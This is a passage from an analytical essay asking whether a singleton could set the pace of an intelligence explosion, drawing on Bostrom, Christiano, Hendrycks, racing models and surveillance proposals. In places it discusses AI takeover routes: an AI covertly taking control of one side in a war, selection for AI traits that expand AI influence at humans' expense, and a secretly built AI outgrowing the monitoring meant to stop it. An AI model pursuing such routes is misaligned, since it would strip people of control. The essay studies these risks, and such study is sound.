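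The jump needed depends heavily on the starting budget. A company spending 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold improvement to reach the same ten trillion. Concentrated investment therefore makes a decisive lead easier to reach than Christiano's figure suggests, though such a developer would be large, conspicuous and dependent on many outside suppliers.

Christiano accepted that very fast changes could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But if others saw the change coming, they would invest in the same resource beforehand, and governments might seize the company. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets by force than to succeed in taking everyone else's.

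It is harder to argue now than in 2014 that an intelligence explosion would happen while nobody powerful was paying attention, because METR and several forecasters publicly described the acceleration in November 2026. Governments could still misjudge its size or timing, and the most important information is inside the companies.

Other members of the reading group thought Christiano had set the bar too high, because a project could become dominant without controlling most of the economy. Overcoming the armed forces might be enough. They cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred men, though the Spanish also had many thousands of local allies and the help of diseases to which they were immune. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a human war and gradually taking control of that side.

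A small organisation can gain control of a large one through lobbying or subversion, which seems a more plausible route for a company than fighting a major state. He makes the same point in his review. A government could also take over a leading company, which would put the company's lead in AI and an existing army under one command.

Without a sudden explosion, states are the strongest candidates for gaining a decisive lead. Christiano himself told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. A commenter on the 2011 debate noted that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and that four years would be a very long time during an intelligence explosion.

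The American monopoly also shows how uncertain the later steps are. The United States had a weapon nobody else had, but did not form a singleton. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, so destroying several of its cities might not have defeated it.

"The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The war shows how badly an army can lose to one with better sensors, aircraft and weapons, but the coalition had already built that equipment. Whoever has a software lead must still design, test and manufacture equipment before gaining a similar military advantage, and chip factories alone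 take years to build.

Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty when discussing nanotechnology. The first country to make self-replicating machines would still need to design weapons or surveillance systems for them to build, so a one-week lead might be far too short. Its rivals would still have their nuclear missiles. Cyberattacks and persuasion would avoid much of the manufacturing delay, but nobody knows whether they could neutralise a nuclear power.

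The lead must also belong to one decision-maker. An AI could do more than all of humanity combined and still give nobody a strategic advantage if different owners controlled its copies. Grace describes this as the usual outcome for a new technology. Developers make this outcome more likely when they sell access to their best systems, and make Bostrom's scenario more likely when they keep those systems for internal research.

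A fast explosion therefore makes a singleton more likely but does not guarantee one. The case is fairly strong if one project does most of its own research, has at least as many chips as its rivals and can prevent theft for the critical months. The project would also need a way to turn better software into control over states, and there is the least evidence for this last condition.

### Would it arrive before, during or after the explosion?

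A singleton that forms because of an explosion cannot have set the pace of the part that has already happened. In the pure version of Bostrom's argument, a project gains control because it gets through the whole takeoff in days or weeks, so the explosion is over before the project has the power to slow anyone else down.

A singleton could still greatly influence the post-human transition. A software explosion might end with superhuman AI in a world whose factories, laws and people had barely changed. The singleton could then decide how quickly to build new industry, allow human enhancement or create uploads. If those changes would otherwise take years or decades, most of the changes people would notice might still lie ahead.

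A singleton that formed during the explosion could control the pace of the rest of it. The accelerating example, with the follower again four months behind, shows how much of the explosion would be left, depending on how large a lead was needed to gain control.

| Leader's advantage in software | Time when the leader reaches it | Leader's gain since the start | Time left before the path reaches infinity |
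|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 years | 6-fold | almost 10 months |
| 10 times | 1.85 years | 170-fold | 8 weeks |
| 100 times | 1.96 years | 2,900-fold | 2 weeks |

Nobody knows which of these leads, if any, would be decisive. If it took a tenfold lead, more than 90% of the time would have passed before the leader could impose its will, but much of the growth would still be ahead. Davidson and colleagues put the limit for software very roughly at a trillionfold, and a 170-fold gain is less than a fifth of the way there, counted in factors of ten.

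If the leader stopped its own research, it would have about twice as long to bring the follower under control, because the follower would need four months to catch up. The leader's advantage would shrink during that time, from tenfold to about 4.3-fold after two months. A leader that wanted to slow the explosion would therefore have to restrain its rivals quickly or resume its research.

An early singleton of this kind also depends on the leader reaching what Bostrom calls crossover, which *Superintelligence 6* describes as the level at which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Before then, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world. As Grace observes, this suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate, so a decisive lead is unlikely before crossover.

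A faster takeoff is more likely to give one project or state a decisive lead, but it leaves less time to use that lead to change the pace. A singleton would therefore have the best chance of controlling the pace if the takeoff were fairly long and one project or state already did a large share of the world's research.

A singleton can set the pace of an intelligence explosion from the start only if it already exists when the explosion begins. It would therefore have to form through agreement, conquest or some other technology, not by using the explosion to defeat its rivals. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever won the race. He also warns that creating one by force could be harmful and risky while its opponents still have significant power.

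Hanson described a similar choice in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a reply to two researchers who wanted progress to slow until developers knew how to give AI stable, desirable goals. Either every team would have to agree to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use them and then stop the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require.

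Only an agreement among all the teams could set the pace from the start, because the first successful team would already have gone through much of its own explosion by the time it could control the others. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a singleton would have to form within about a year to be in place before the explosion starts.

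## Why might no one control the pace?

If no singleton exists when an intelligence explosion begins, separate companies and states will together set its speed, and perhaps none of them will get the speed it wants. Similarly, in some fisheries each boat takes as much as it can, so nobody decides the total catch, even though every crew would earn more over the years if they all held back. But a coastguard could still limit the catch by enforcing a quota. In the same way, showing that nobody controls the pace of AI would not show that a singleton couldn't, which is harder to establish.

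### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

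A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all settle on

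s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or on full precautions if this comes to more than 1. Take two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 1. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, so its chance of a successful project is one in four, when it would have been one in two if both had taken full precautions. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only one race in eight. Racing makes both teams worse off, and neither can escape by being careful on its own.

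The more surprising result concerns information. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four cases and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
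| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams take full precautions when they know nothing, but run a 42% risk of disaster once they can see each other's capability. This happens because the leader's safety level then depends on its lead. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5, since the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping every precaution. If the teams are level, any precaution by one team would let the other overtake it by taking none. Teams that don't know how close the race is have to weigh all the possibilities, and in most of them cutting corners wouldn't change who wins.

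In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but full information is sometimes safer than partial information, as in the third row. This happens when enmity is low and skill matters little. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, whereas a team that knows every team's capability cuts corners only if another team is close behind.

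METR's November 2026 report showed Anthropic's rivals roughly how fast the company was improving. In this model, publishing that kind of information usually makes a race more dangerous. But the model leaves out governments, and a government would need the same information to slow the race. The model also has no dates, so it gives the chance that the winner cut corners but not how much sooner the AI arrives as a result.

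In 1998 Vinge imagined how such a race might end. Two states have military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, and each is convinced that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with improving technology, and in the final hours of the race both take very big risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. His story is close to the model's worst case, with maximum enmity and nearly full information. The model also leaves out acceleration, which would widen the gap in capability and give a state that is slightly behind more reason to take risks near the end.

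The risk of disaster depends heavily on how bad the racers think losing would be, and they may be wrong. In the earlier example of two rivals with µ = 1 who know nobody's capability, the risk is 50% if both regard losing as no better than a disaster, but zero if both place it halfway between success and disaster. An exaggerated fear of coming second could therefore account for the entire danger. There are reasons to suspect exaggeration, since new technologies usually spread and the American monopoly on atomic weapons did not produce a singleton. Companies seeking investment and ministries seeking budgets also benefit from describing second place as ruin.

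But a fast software explosion might leave the runner-up powerless, and a government that doubts the value of the prize must still worry about a rival that believes in it. Correcting the mistake would help only if each side could see that the other had corrected it.

Racing would rule out control only if the racers could not reach an agreement that they could check and nobody was strong enough to impose one. The model does not establish either condition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing to take more precautions than the teams would choose separately. A singleton would end the race because it would have no rivals. The model is good evidence that nobody would control the pace among bitter rivals, but it provides little evidence about other situations.

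### Selection against restraint

Selection could set the pace even if nobody decided to race, because whoever grows fastest comes to make up most of the world. Bostrom describes how this worked between countries and cultures. If one adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform.

Suppose a careful AI company grows by 20% a year while a reckless rival of the same size doubles every year. The careful company has 38% of their combined business after one year, 7% after five and 0.6% after ten. By then the reckless company has nearly all of the business, even though the careful one has not become less careful.

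Similar pressures act on human populations. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that regards high fertility as a blessing. According to a count from the 1980s, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, so the sect grew even though many members left. Biological evolution takes many generations to change how people behave, but the spread of ideas can change it sooner. A population of uploads could change much faster than either process allows because uploads could copy themselves. Bostrom warns that their numbers could soon exceed what their resources could support unless somebody limited the copying.

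Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the argument to AI systems. Selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so he expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines a selfish trait as one that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors would have such a trait, even if everyone involved was pleased with the results. This affects speed because a company that waited to understand each system before using it to build the next would fall behind one that did not.

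Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and they would need people less as AI took over more of the work.

Selection works against restraint only under certain rules. If a government fined the reckless company until its growth fell below 20%, the careful one would grow faster. Breeders used selection to make dogs far more docile than wolves. AI developers and their customers already choose which systems to copy, so a trait that alarmed them enough could be a disadvantage. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for traits that customers like or cannot detect.

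Bostrom's paper on human evolution argues that, under certain conditions, the only way to escape the bad outcomes would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution favors. He thinks a singleton could control even the direction of evolution. For him, selection is a reason to want a singleton, and it would make one powerless only if the singleton could not change which traits evolution favors.

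Even a singleton might not control the pace, because the departments, companies and AI systems beneath it would still compete for money and computing power. Those that quietly exceeded its limits might grow at the expense of those that obeyed. The singleton would have to find and correct violations faster than the violators gained from them, for as long as it wanted the limits to last.

Selection also takes time. If the explosion lasted a year, the careful company in the example would still have more than a third of the business at the end, so the choices of a few directors and ministers would matter more than which company was fitter. Selection among AI systems could be much faster, since one laboratory can test and discard thousands of variants in a year.

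Competition need not be as brutal as the word "selection" suggests. In a 1996 essay, Vinge pointed out that bacteria exchange genes so widely that the losers contribute to later solutions, and that much of a failed company's knowledge survives it. He thought competition between post-human minds might be more like this. Even this milder competition would have no one in charge, just as no one directs the exchange of genes among bacteria.

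### Technological determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and that societies have to adapt to it. Bostrom has proposed a related but more cautious view, the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If funders neglect one line of research, scientists may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected line so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

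He allows that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. People might also never develop some technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere.

The conjecture does not predict when anything will happen. Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time, in another place or not at all, with inventions arriving only slowly. People may also choose not to use a capability they have. The conjecture is therefore compatible with slowing, reordering or steering a post-human transition. It conflicts only with stopping the transition forever while the rest of science continues, and a singleton that did so would be a counterexample.

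Bostrom's point about tiny efforts remains a serious practical problem for a long ban. If the cost of building a dangerous system halved every year, a billion-dollar project would cost about a million dollars after ten years. An authority that began by watching a handful of giant companies would then have to watch thousands of small ones. The same progress might also improve its monitoring, so the ban would not necessarily fail, but the authority could not rely on the methods that worked in the first year.

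In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition might make technology follow a fixed path. In his account, states and companies that neglect useful technologies tend to lose wars and markets, so in the long run competition confines societies to certain paths, even if most of their members would have preferred others. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a criticism, but Dafoe thought the idea deserved more respect. Vinge expected the pressure to adopt new technology to become especially strong, because new systems would be so superior and so easy to install that even owners with enormous investments in older ones would have to switch.

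Dafoe also thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Someone studying a single laboratory will see people arguing over what to build, while someone comparing economies over two centuries will see that nearly all the successful ones industrialised, whatever their founders intended.

An intelligence explosion doesn't fit neatly into either scale. Its effects could be as large as the Industrial Revolution's, but it might last only a year or two and involve only a few companies. That would leave little time for competition to eliminate anyone who chose differently. Dafoe's mechanism therefore gives more reason to expect that humanity will eventually build very capable AI than to expect that it will do so at any particular speed.

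The mechanism also depends on competition. A state with equally strong rivals has more to fear from falling behind than one that dominates its neighbours, so the pressure to adopt new technology is probably stronger when power is evenly balanced. Under a singleton, the external pressure would disappear. Determinism would then rule out control by the singleton only if something else drove technology forward, such as cheating by those under its rule or its own desire for what the technology could do.

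Believing that an outcome is inevitable may also help bring it about. Dotson (2015) examines the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and applies this to "permissionless innovation", the idea that innovators should not need prior approval. If officials believe that nobody can slow AI, they have little reason to create an inspectorate or a treaty that could. Later observers may then take the fact that nobody tried as proof that trying would have failed.

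### Momentum

Some people think the process is too powerful for anyone to alter, whatever drives it. In a 1998 mailing list discussion with Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought that sooner was not always better and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky replied that delay would always do harm, though how much depended on the circumstances. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, although people could get run over trying to slow it down.

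Yudkowsky gave little evidence that slowing down is impossible. His main argument was that it could never be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake, which is only a reason not to slow down. The two claims also fit together badly, because a delay can make matters worse only if somebody can cause one. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger and now argues for an international halt to superintelligence development.

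Vinge found Yudkowsky's position attractive and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies have presented something as both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either, but added that sometimes it is both. He hoped for a slow transition, which he considered much safer.

In February, the economics blogger Noah Smith claimed in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that AI had left humanity with little control over its destiny. He made a more detailed argument in November, after METR's report. If some level of capability is enough to start an explosion, he reasoned, slower progress will still reach that level. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thought sufficiently frightened governments could arrange a slowdown, but did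 not believe they could arrange a halt.

He also doubted that the extra years would make the explosion safe, because research on controlling AI would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. He questioned whether an explosion would differ much from what was already happening, since even at the current rate of progress, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a few years.

Smith's argument is more careful than the comparison with a truck, and he concedes more. If governments could halve the rate of progress for several years, they would control the pace in the sense used here. Smith denies that this would be worth much, but that is a separate question, which depends on what people did with the time.

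He also treats the starting point of the explosion as fixed. In Burtsev's model, laboratories that shared fewer improvements would need more capable systems to set one off. A slowdown could also continue after the explosion began. In the earlier accelerating example, with r = 2 and growth proportional to the number of chips, halving the number of research chips would stretch the two years to four. A government might lose control by then, because the companies it was trying to limit would have far more capable AI than it did. But it would fail because it lacked power, and an authority with better AI than the companies might not have that problem.

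AI progress doesn't have momentum in the literal sense, because it doesn't continue once its inputs stop. A training run, for example, ends when the electricity is cut. The knowledge, the equipment and the desire to start again remain after a shutdown, and they can be very durable. Vinge agreed with another commentator, Anders Sandberg, that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress. But whether anyone restarts the work depends on who has the chips and what they stand to gain, which racing and selection already explain. Momentum adds little to those explanations beyond the point that a pause doesn't erase what people have learned.

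### Earlier transitions

Hanson has argued that no one planned the great transitions of the past, to farming and to industry, or decided how fast they should go. Each drastically cut the time the world economy took to double. If AI causes another such transition, controlling it would be unprecedented.

This is good evidence of what happens when nobody makes a special effort, but much weaker evidence of what is possible, partly because there are so few cases and partly because the people living through the earliest ones had no way of knowing they were. Bostrom points out that for most of history, technology changed so slowly that people could have noticed only by comparing distant periods, and they lacked the records and archaeological methods to do so. He quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found no sign in the writings of the first stratified societies that anyone expected ordinary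 people's material conditions to change.

People in 2026 have measurements of AI progress, forecasts of what may come next and a fairly good idea of which companies own the most chips. Early farmers had nothing comparable. But no one governed the whole world during either earlier transition, and no one does now, so better foresight has removed only one obstacle to control.

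## What would a singleton need in order to set the pace?

A singleton that already existed when an intelligence explosion became possible would have no rivals, so it could take full precautions without falling behind. It could solve the coordination problem between companies or regions by imposing the same limit on all of them. It could also change which traits and projects succeed, for instance by moving chips and money from developers that broke the limits to those that kept to them.

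People under a singleton might still hurry, though. In the earlier example, careful developers grow by 20% a year and reckless ones double. A singleton that shut down every reckless developer it found would have to find more than 40% of them each year to stop them from gaining on the careful ones. If AI let the reckless ones double every three months, the singleton would have to find about 93% each year.

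To control the pace, a singleton would have to detect the relevant work wherever it happened and stop it in time. It would also have to know which work was dangerous, maintain its policy for as long as the danger lasted, and prevent its own officials, companies and AI systems from evading it.

### Seeing the work and stopping it

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes what monitoring and enforcement might involve. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that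 it is false.

Bostrom thinks the world lacks two capacities it would need for general protection. One is global governance, a reliable way to solve the most serious coordination problems between states. The other is preventive policing, the ability to stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. A singleton has the first almost by definition but could easily lack the second. For example, a world government that could defeat any army might still be unable to find a laboratory in a warehouse.

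How much policing a singleton would need depends on how hard the dangerous technology is to build. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The need for large stocks of advanced chips currently limits AI development in a similar way. Bostrom classes a race to superintelligence as a problem of powerful actors with bad incentives, which global governance could solve by prohibition. If a small group could build a superintelligence, the singleton would also have to police small groups.

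For the hardest cases, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he calls a "freedom tag" for the name's Orwellian sound. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output. Encryption would offer little protection, because the cameras could see what people typed and read.

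This system watches people, but during an intelligence explosion most researchers would be software. They would have no hands or screens to film, so a singleton would have to monitor the computers they ran on. As long as AI research needs huge data centres, that should be much easier and much less intrusive than watching everybody.

The singleton would also have to act quickly. Bostrom warns that the time between discovering a danger and needing to stop it could be as short as hours or days, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He suggests it may be possible to build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but accepts that this would make oppression more likely. Eth and Davidson say that in a software explosion, safeguards that were adequate at the start could quickly become insufficient. In the earlier example with r = 2, an inspector who came once a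 year would find on the first visit that software had become four times as efficient, and by the second, its efficiency in the model would be infinite.

Slowing the transition requires less reliable enforcement than stopping it. Bostrom points out that governments can limit a pollutant that builds up slowly even if a few polluters break the rules, because they can punish offenders afterwards. A slowdown could tolerate some cheating in the same way, but if a single cheat could start an intelligence explosion, enforcement would have to be nearly perfect.

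In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups, and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance. The warning is mainly a reason not to create a singleton. His doubt matters more to what a singleton would need, because it could control AI with far less surveillance if dangerous systems stayed expensive.

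### When fewer chips are enough

The number of chips needed to reach a given capability has been falling as training methods improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast. For each level of a capability index, it fits a line through the 2023–2025 models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation required fell 16-fold a year using the median of these lines, or about 60-fold using a weighted average. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. An older estimate, from data up to 2023, was threefold a year.

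Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today. The table shows how many it would take later if training runs stayed the same length and chips did not improve.

| Years from now | If the requirement falls 2-fold a year | 6-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 17,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 2,800 | 250 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 460 | 13 |

At $30,000 a chip, the hardware would cost three billion dollars today. If that cost fell 20-fold each year, it would be less than $400,000 after three years, which thousands of organisations could afford. An authority with a 99% chance of catching any one project has about a 90% chance of catching all ten of ten independent projects, but almost no chance of catching all of a thousand.

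The first two columns mark the ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which estimates that algorithms improve roughly two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but calls this method quite unreliable. The fastest estimates may also be too high because developers can tune small models to do well on the tests.

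Small groups might benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study by Gundlach and colleagues that Tadepalli used, indicates that much of the measured progress may depend on growing computing power. If so, a hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips would gain much less from modern methods than a company with a hundred thousand.

A singleton could also slow the fall by restricting research on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this alongside limits on the size of training runs, which the parties could adjust over time. In the table, reducing progress from 20-fold to twofold a year would leave the requirement after three years at 12,500 chips instead of 13 chips. But research on algorithms needs less equipment than a huge training run, so it would probably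 be harder to find.

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer achieve more with the same budget. The biggest investor reaches a dangerous capability first and has moved well beyond it by the time smaller investors reach it. A singleton in this position could use its better AI to find hidden projects and defend against them.

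But if the singleton stopped improving its own systems, it would lose the performance effect while the access effect continued. It would still have far more chips than any violator and could run many more copies of its existing systems. A long halt, however, might force it to choose between letting violators catch up and developing more advanced AI to police them.

### Knowing what to stop and what to speed up

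A singleton would have to judge which technological work is dangerous, because banning all of it would not be a safe alternative. Bostrom argues that halting technology in general would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and would sacrifice so much that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe.

Even a well-coordinated world could get this judgement wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test, expected a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight. They assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom calls a technology "Type-0" if its hidden risks would lead to disaster even with adequate coordination, because everyone involved would agree to go ahead.

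If a singleton permitted fully automated AI research because it believed that r, the return to research, was 0.8, and the true value was 1.4, it would start the intelligence explosion it meant to avoid. That error would be proportionally smaller than the one in the predicted yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test. For this kind of reason, Assadi treats knowledge and coordination as separate requirements in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and leaves open whether anyone could know enough about the long-run consequences of their choices.

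A singleton with some idea of which technologies were dangerous could change the order in which technologies arrived. It could slow down harmful ones, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up protective ones. Bostrom calls this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight, leaving the world exposed for three years. Halving the speed of all research would move the arrivals to years 10 and 16 and extend the exposure to six years. If the singleton instead delayed the danger by two years and brought the defence forward by one, both would arrive in year seven. A general slowdown could still help if people used the extra years to prepare in other ways, but it would not by itself shorten the exposure.

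Bostrom's examples of differential development include improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks and not working on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive has two important limits. First, Bostrom points out that technologies often advance together, so speeding up a defence could bring the danger forward too. For example, an AI good enough to check other AI systems for dangerous behaviour might also be good at designing them. Second, reordering offers no lasting solution if a good defence is much harder to build than the weapon, or if attack keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

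### Keeping to the policy

A singleton might have to restrain AI research for decades, through many changes of leadership. If governments changed every five years and each new one had a 95% chance of keeping the policy, the policy would have about a 36% chance of lasting a century.

Assadi describes how technology could make policies more durable. AI systems need not age or die, they could preserve detailed information about what their makers valued, and people might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Leaders might also live indefinitely if medicine could prevent ageing. Both would reduce the turnover that normally changes a society's values. But a singleton that needed advanced AI to hold its policy steady would have to develop that AI before the policy was secure, and a more durable policy would also make mistakes harder to correct. Bostrom warns that a captured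 world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

A singleton's own agents would be a further danger, since they would have the best equipment and know how the monitoring worked. Even a powerful state can easily lose control of its nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites accounts that American commanders several levels below the president had authority to launch them during part of the Cold War, and that the leaders of the August 1991 Soviet coup held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases during the coup.

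One safeguard he considers is a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only the information it needs. This would make abuse harder, but it might also delay a response that had to come within hours. AI could replace some of the officials, in which case the singleton would have to trust the AI instead.

### From drift to deliberate choice

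*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) places the problem in a much longer history. Physics led to life, and biological evolution led to human culture, both without foresight. Humans can plan, but mostly steer on small and medium scales. Markets, arms races and the spread of ideas still produce large changes that nobody chose.

The Choice Transition is the point when deliberate steering becomes strong enough to shape new forces before they take over. An agent or coalition with enough power could bring it about if it understood how new forces emerge, cared about the long term and could coordinate to act on its plans. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think some agent or group will very likely reach this point eventually. AI could help by improving foresight and coordination, but it could also intensify competition so much that it left little room to pursue broader goals.

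A singleton might never make this transition. It could be shortsighted or have no preferences about the distant future, and let AI research speed up because nobody at the top considered the consequences. Many people with different aims could also make the transition without a single decision-maker if they could anticipate destructive kinds of competition and agree to avoid them.

A reader replying to the original Substack post of *The Choice Transition* argues that a group steering deliberately would have to control all competition, in every dimension and forever, including within its own decisions. Learning may depend on trying variations and keeping the ones that work, so any civilisation still trying to improve might let blind selection back in.

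The demand is too strong, because the account allows new forces as long as the steering group understands and accepts them before they gain much influence. For instance, a government can deliberately let companies compete for customers. But the reply identifies a serious difficulty, which is that the group would have to notice when a contest it had permitted was starting to produce unwanted results. In AI research, which involves testing and discarding many variants, this could be hard even for a singleton.

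### Is the claim true by definition?

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton has effective control over the major features of its domain. If the speed of AI research is one of those features, every singleton controls the pace by definition.

The stronger claim that only a singleton could control the pace has a similar problem, because Bostrom's concept is broad enough to include even a set of shared values. If a dozen states agreed to limit AI research and kept to the agreement for 30 years, someone defending the claim could reply that they had become a singleton, and could say the same of any other success.

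The claim that a singleton could set the pace becomes informative if "singleton" means only a single agency that can defeat every challenger, without assuming that it controls research. Whether it could also find and stop hidden research is then an open question. The answer depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs, how often inspectors find such projects and how quickly they can act. Control looks most plausible while AI research depends on a few large data centres.

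On this narrower definition, it might also be false that only a singleton could control the pace. Assadi argues that competitive pressure could end through a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or defences so strong that each power could ignore its rivals. Such defences involve no global coordination, so they would not create a singleton even on the broad definition. Each power could choose its own speed, but none could choose the speed of the whole world, and defences against invasion might not protect anyone from an accident in a neighbour's laboratory.

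Bostrom's account of a vulnerable world also requires less than a singleton. The world would only need to be able to solve coordination problems with the highest stakes. He allows that either a dominant superpower or powerful multilateral institutions could provide this ability. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) similarly suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could stabilise the world by centralising control of a dangerous technology or by monitoring for attempts to misuse it.

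To set the pace, somebody must be able to detect and stop dangerous work everywhere, including work by the most powerful actors. A singleton would have an advantage here, since no state could refuse inspection or leave the arrangement. It would still have to build the monitoring system and decide what to prohibit.

### Threats that no singleton could prevent

Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its existence. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues that this may be impossible. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eventually eliminate any possible agency, whatever it did. The likeliest example is the end of the universe. Others are the exhaustion of an essential resource and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the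 speed of light and could destroy everything in its path.

If there is a threat that no agency could prevent, such as the death of the universe, then no agency fully meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The simplest fix is to require only that a singleton can defeat challengers and prevent the threats that some agency could prevent. Being unable to prevent the death of the universe would hardly affect a singleton's ability to slow AI research this century.

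Threats that only some singletons could defeat are more relevant. Assadi notes that competition could return whenever civilisations from different planets met, so a singleton on Earth might lose control of the pace to a more advanced neighbour. An AI system developed secretly on Earth could have the same effect. A singleton with good monitoring might stop the system early, but one that didn't find it until it was far more capable than the singleton's own systems might be unable to stop it.

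## Would a singleton choose to go slower, and what would that cost?

A singleton that could set the pace of the transition might still choose a fast one. It would have no rivals to race against, but there are other reasons to hurry. For instance, many people are dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. The choice would depend largely on whose interests the singleton counted, especially whether it counted people who do not exist yet.

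### The case for delay from future generations

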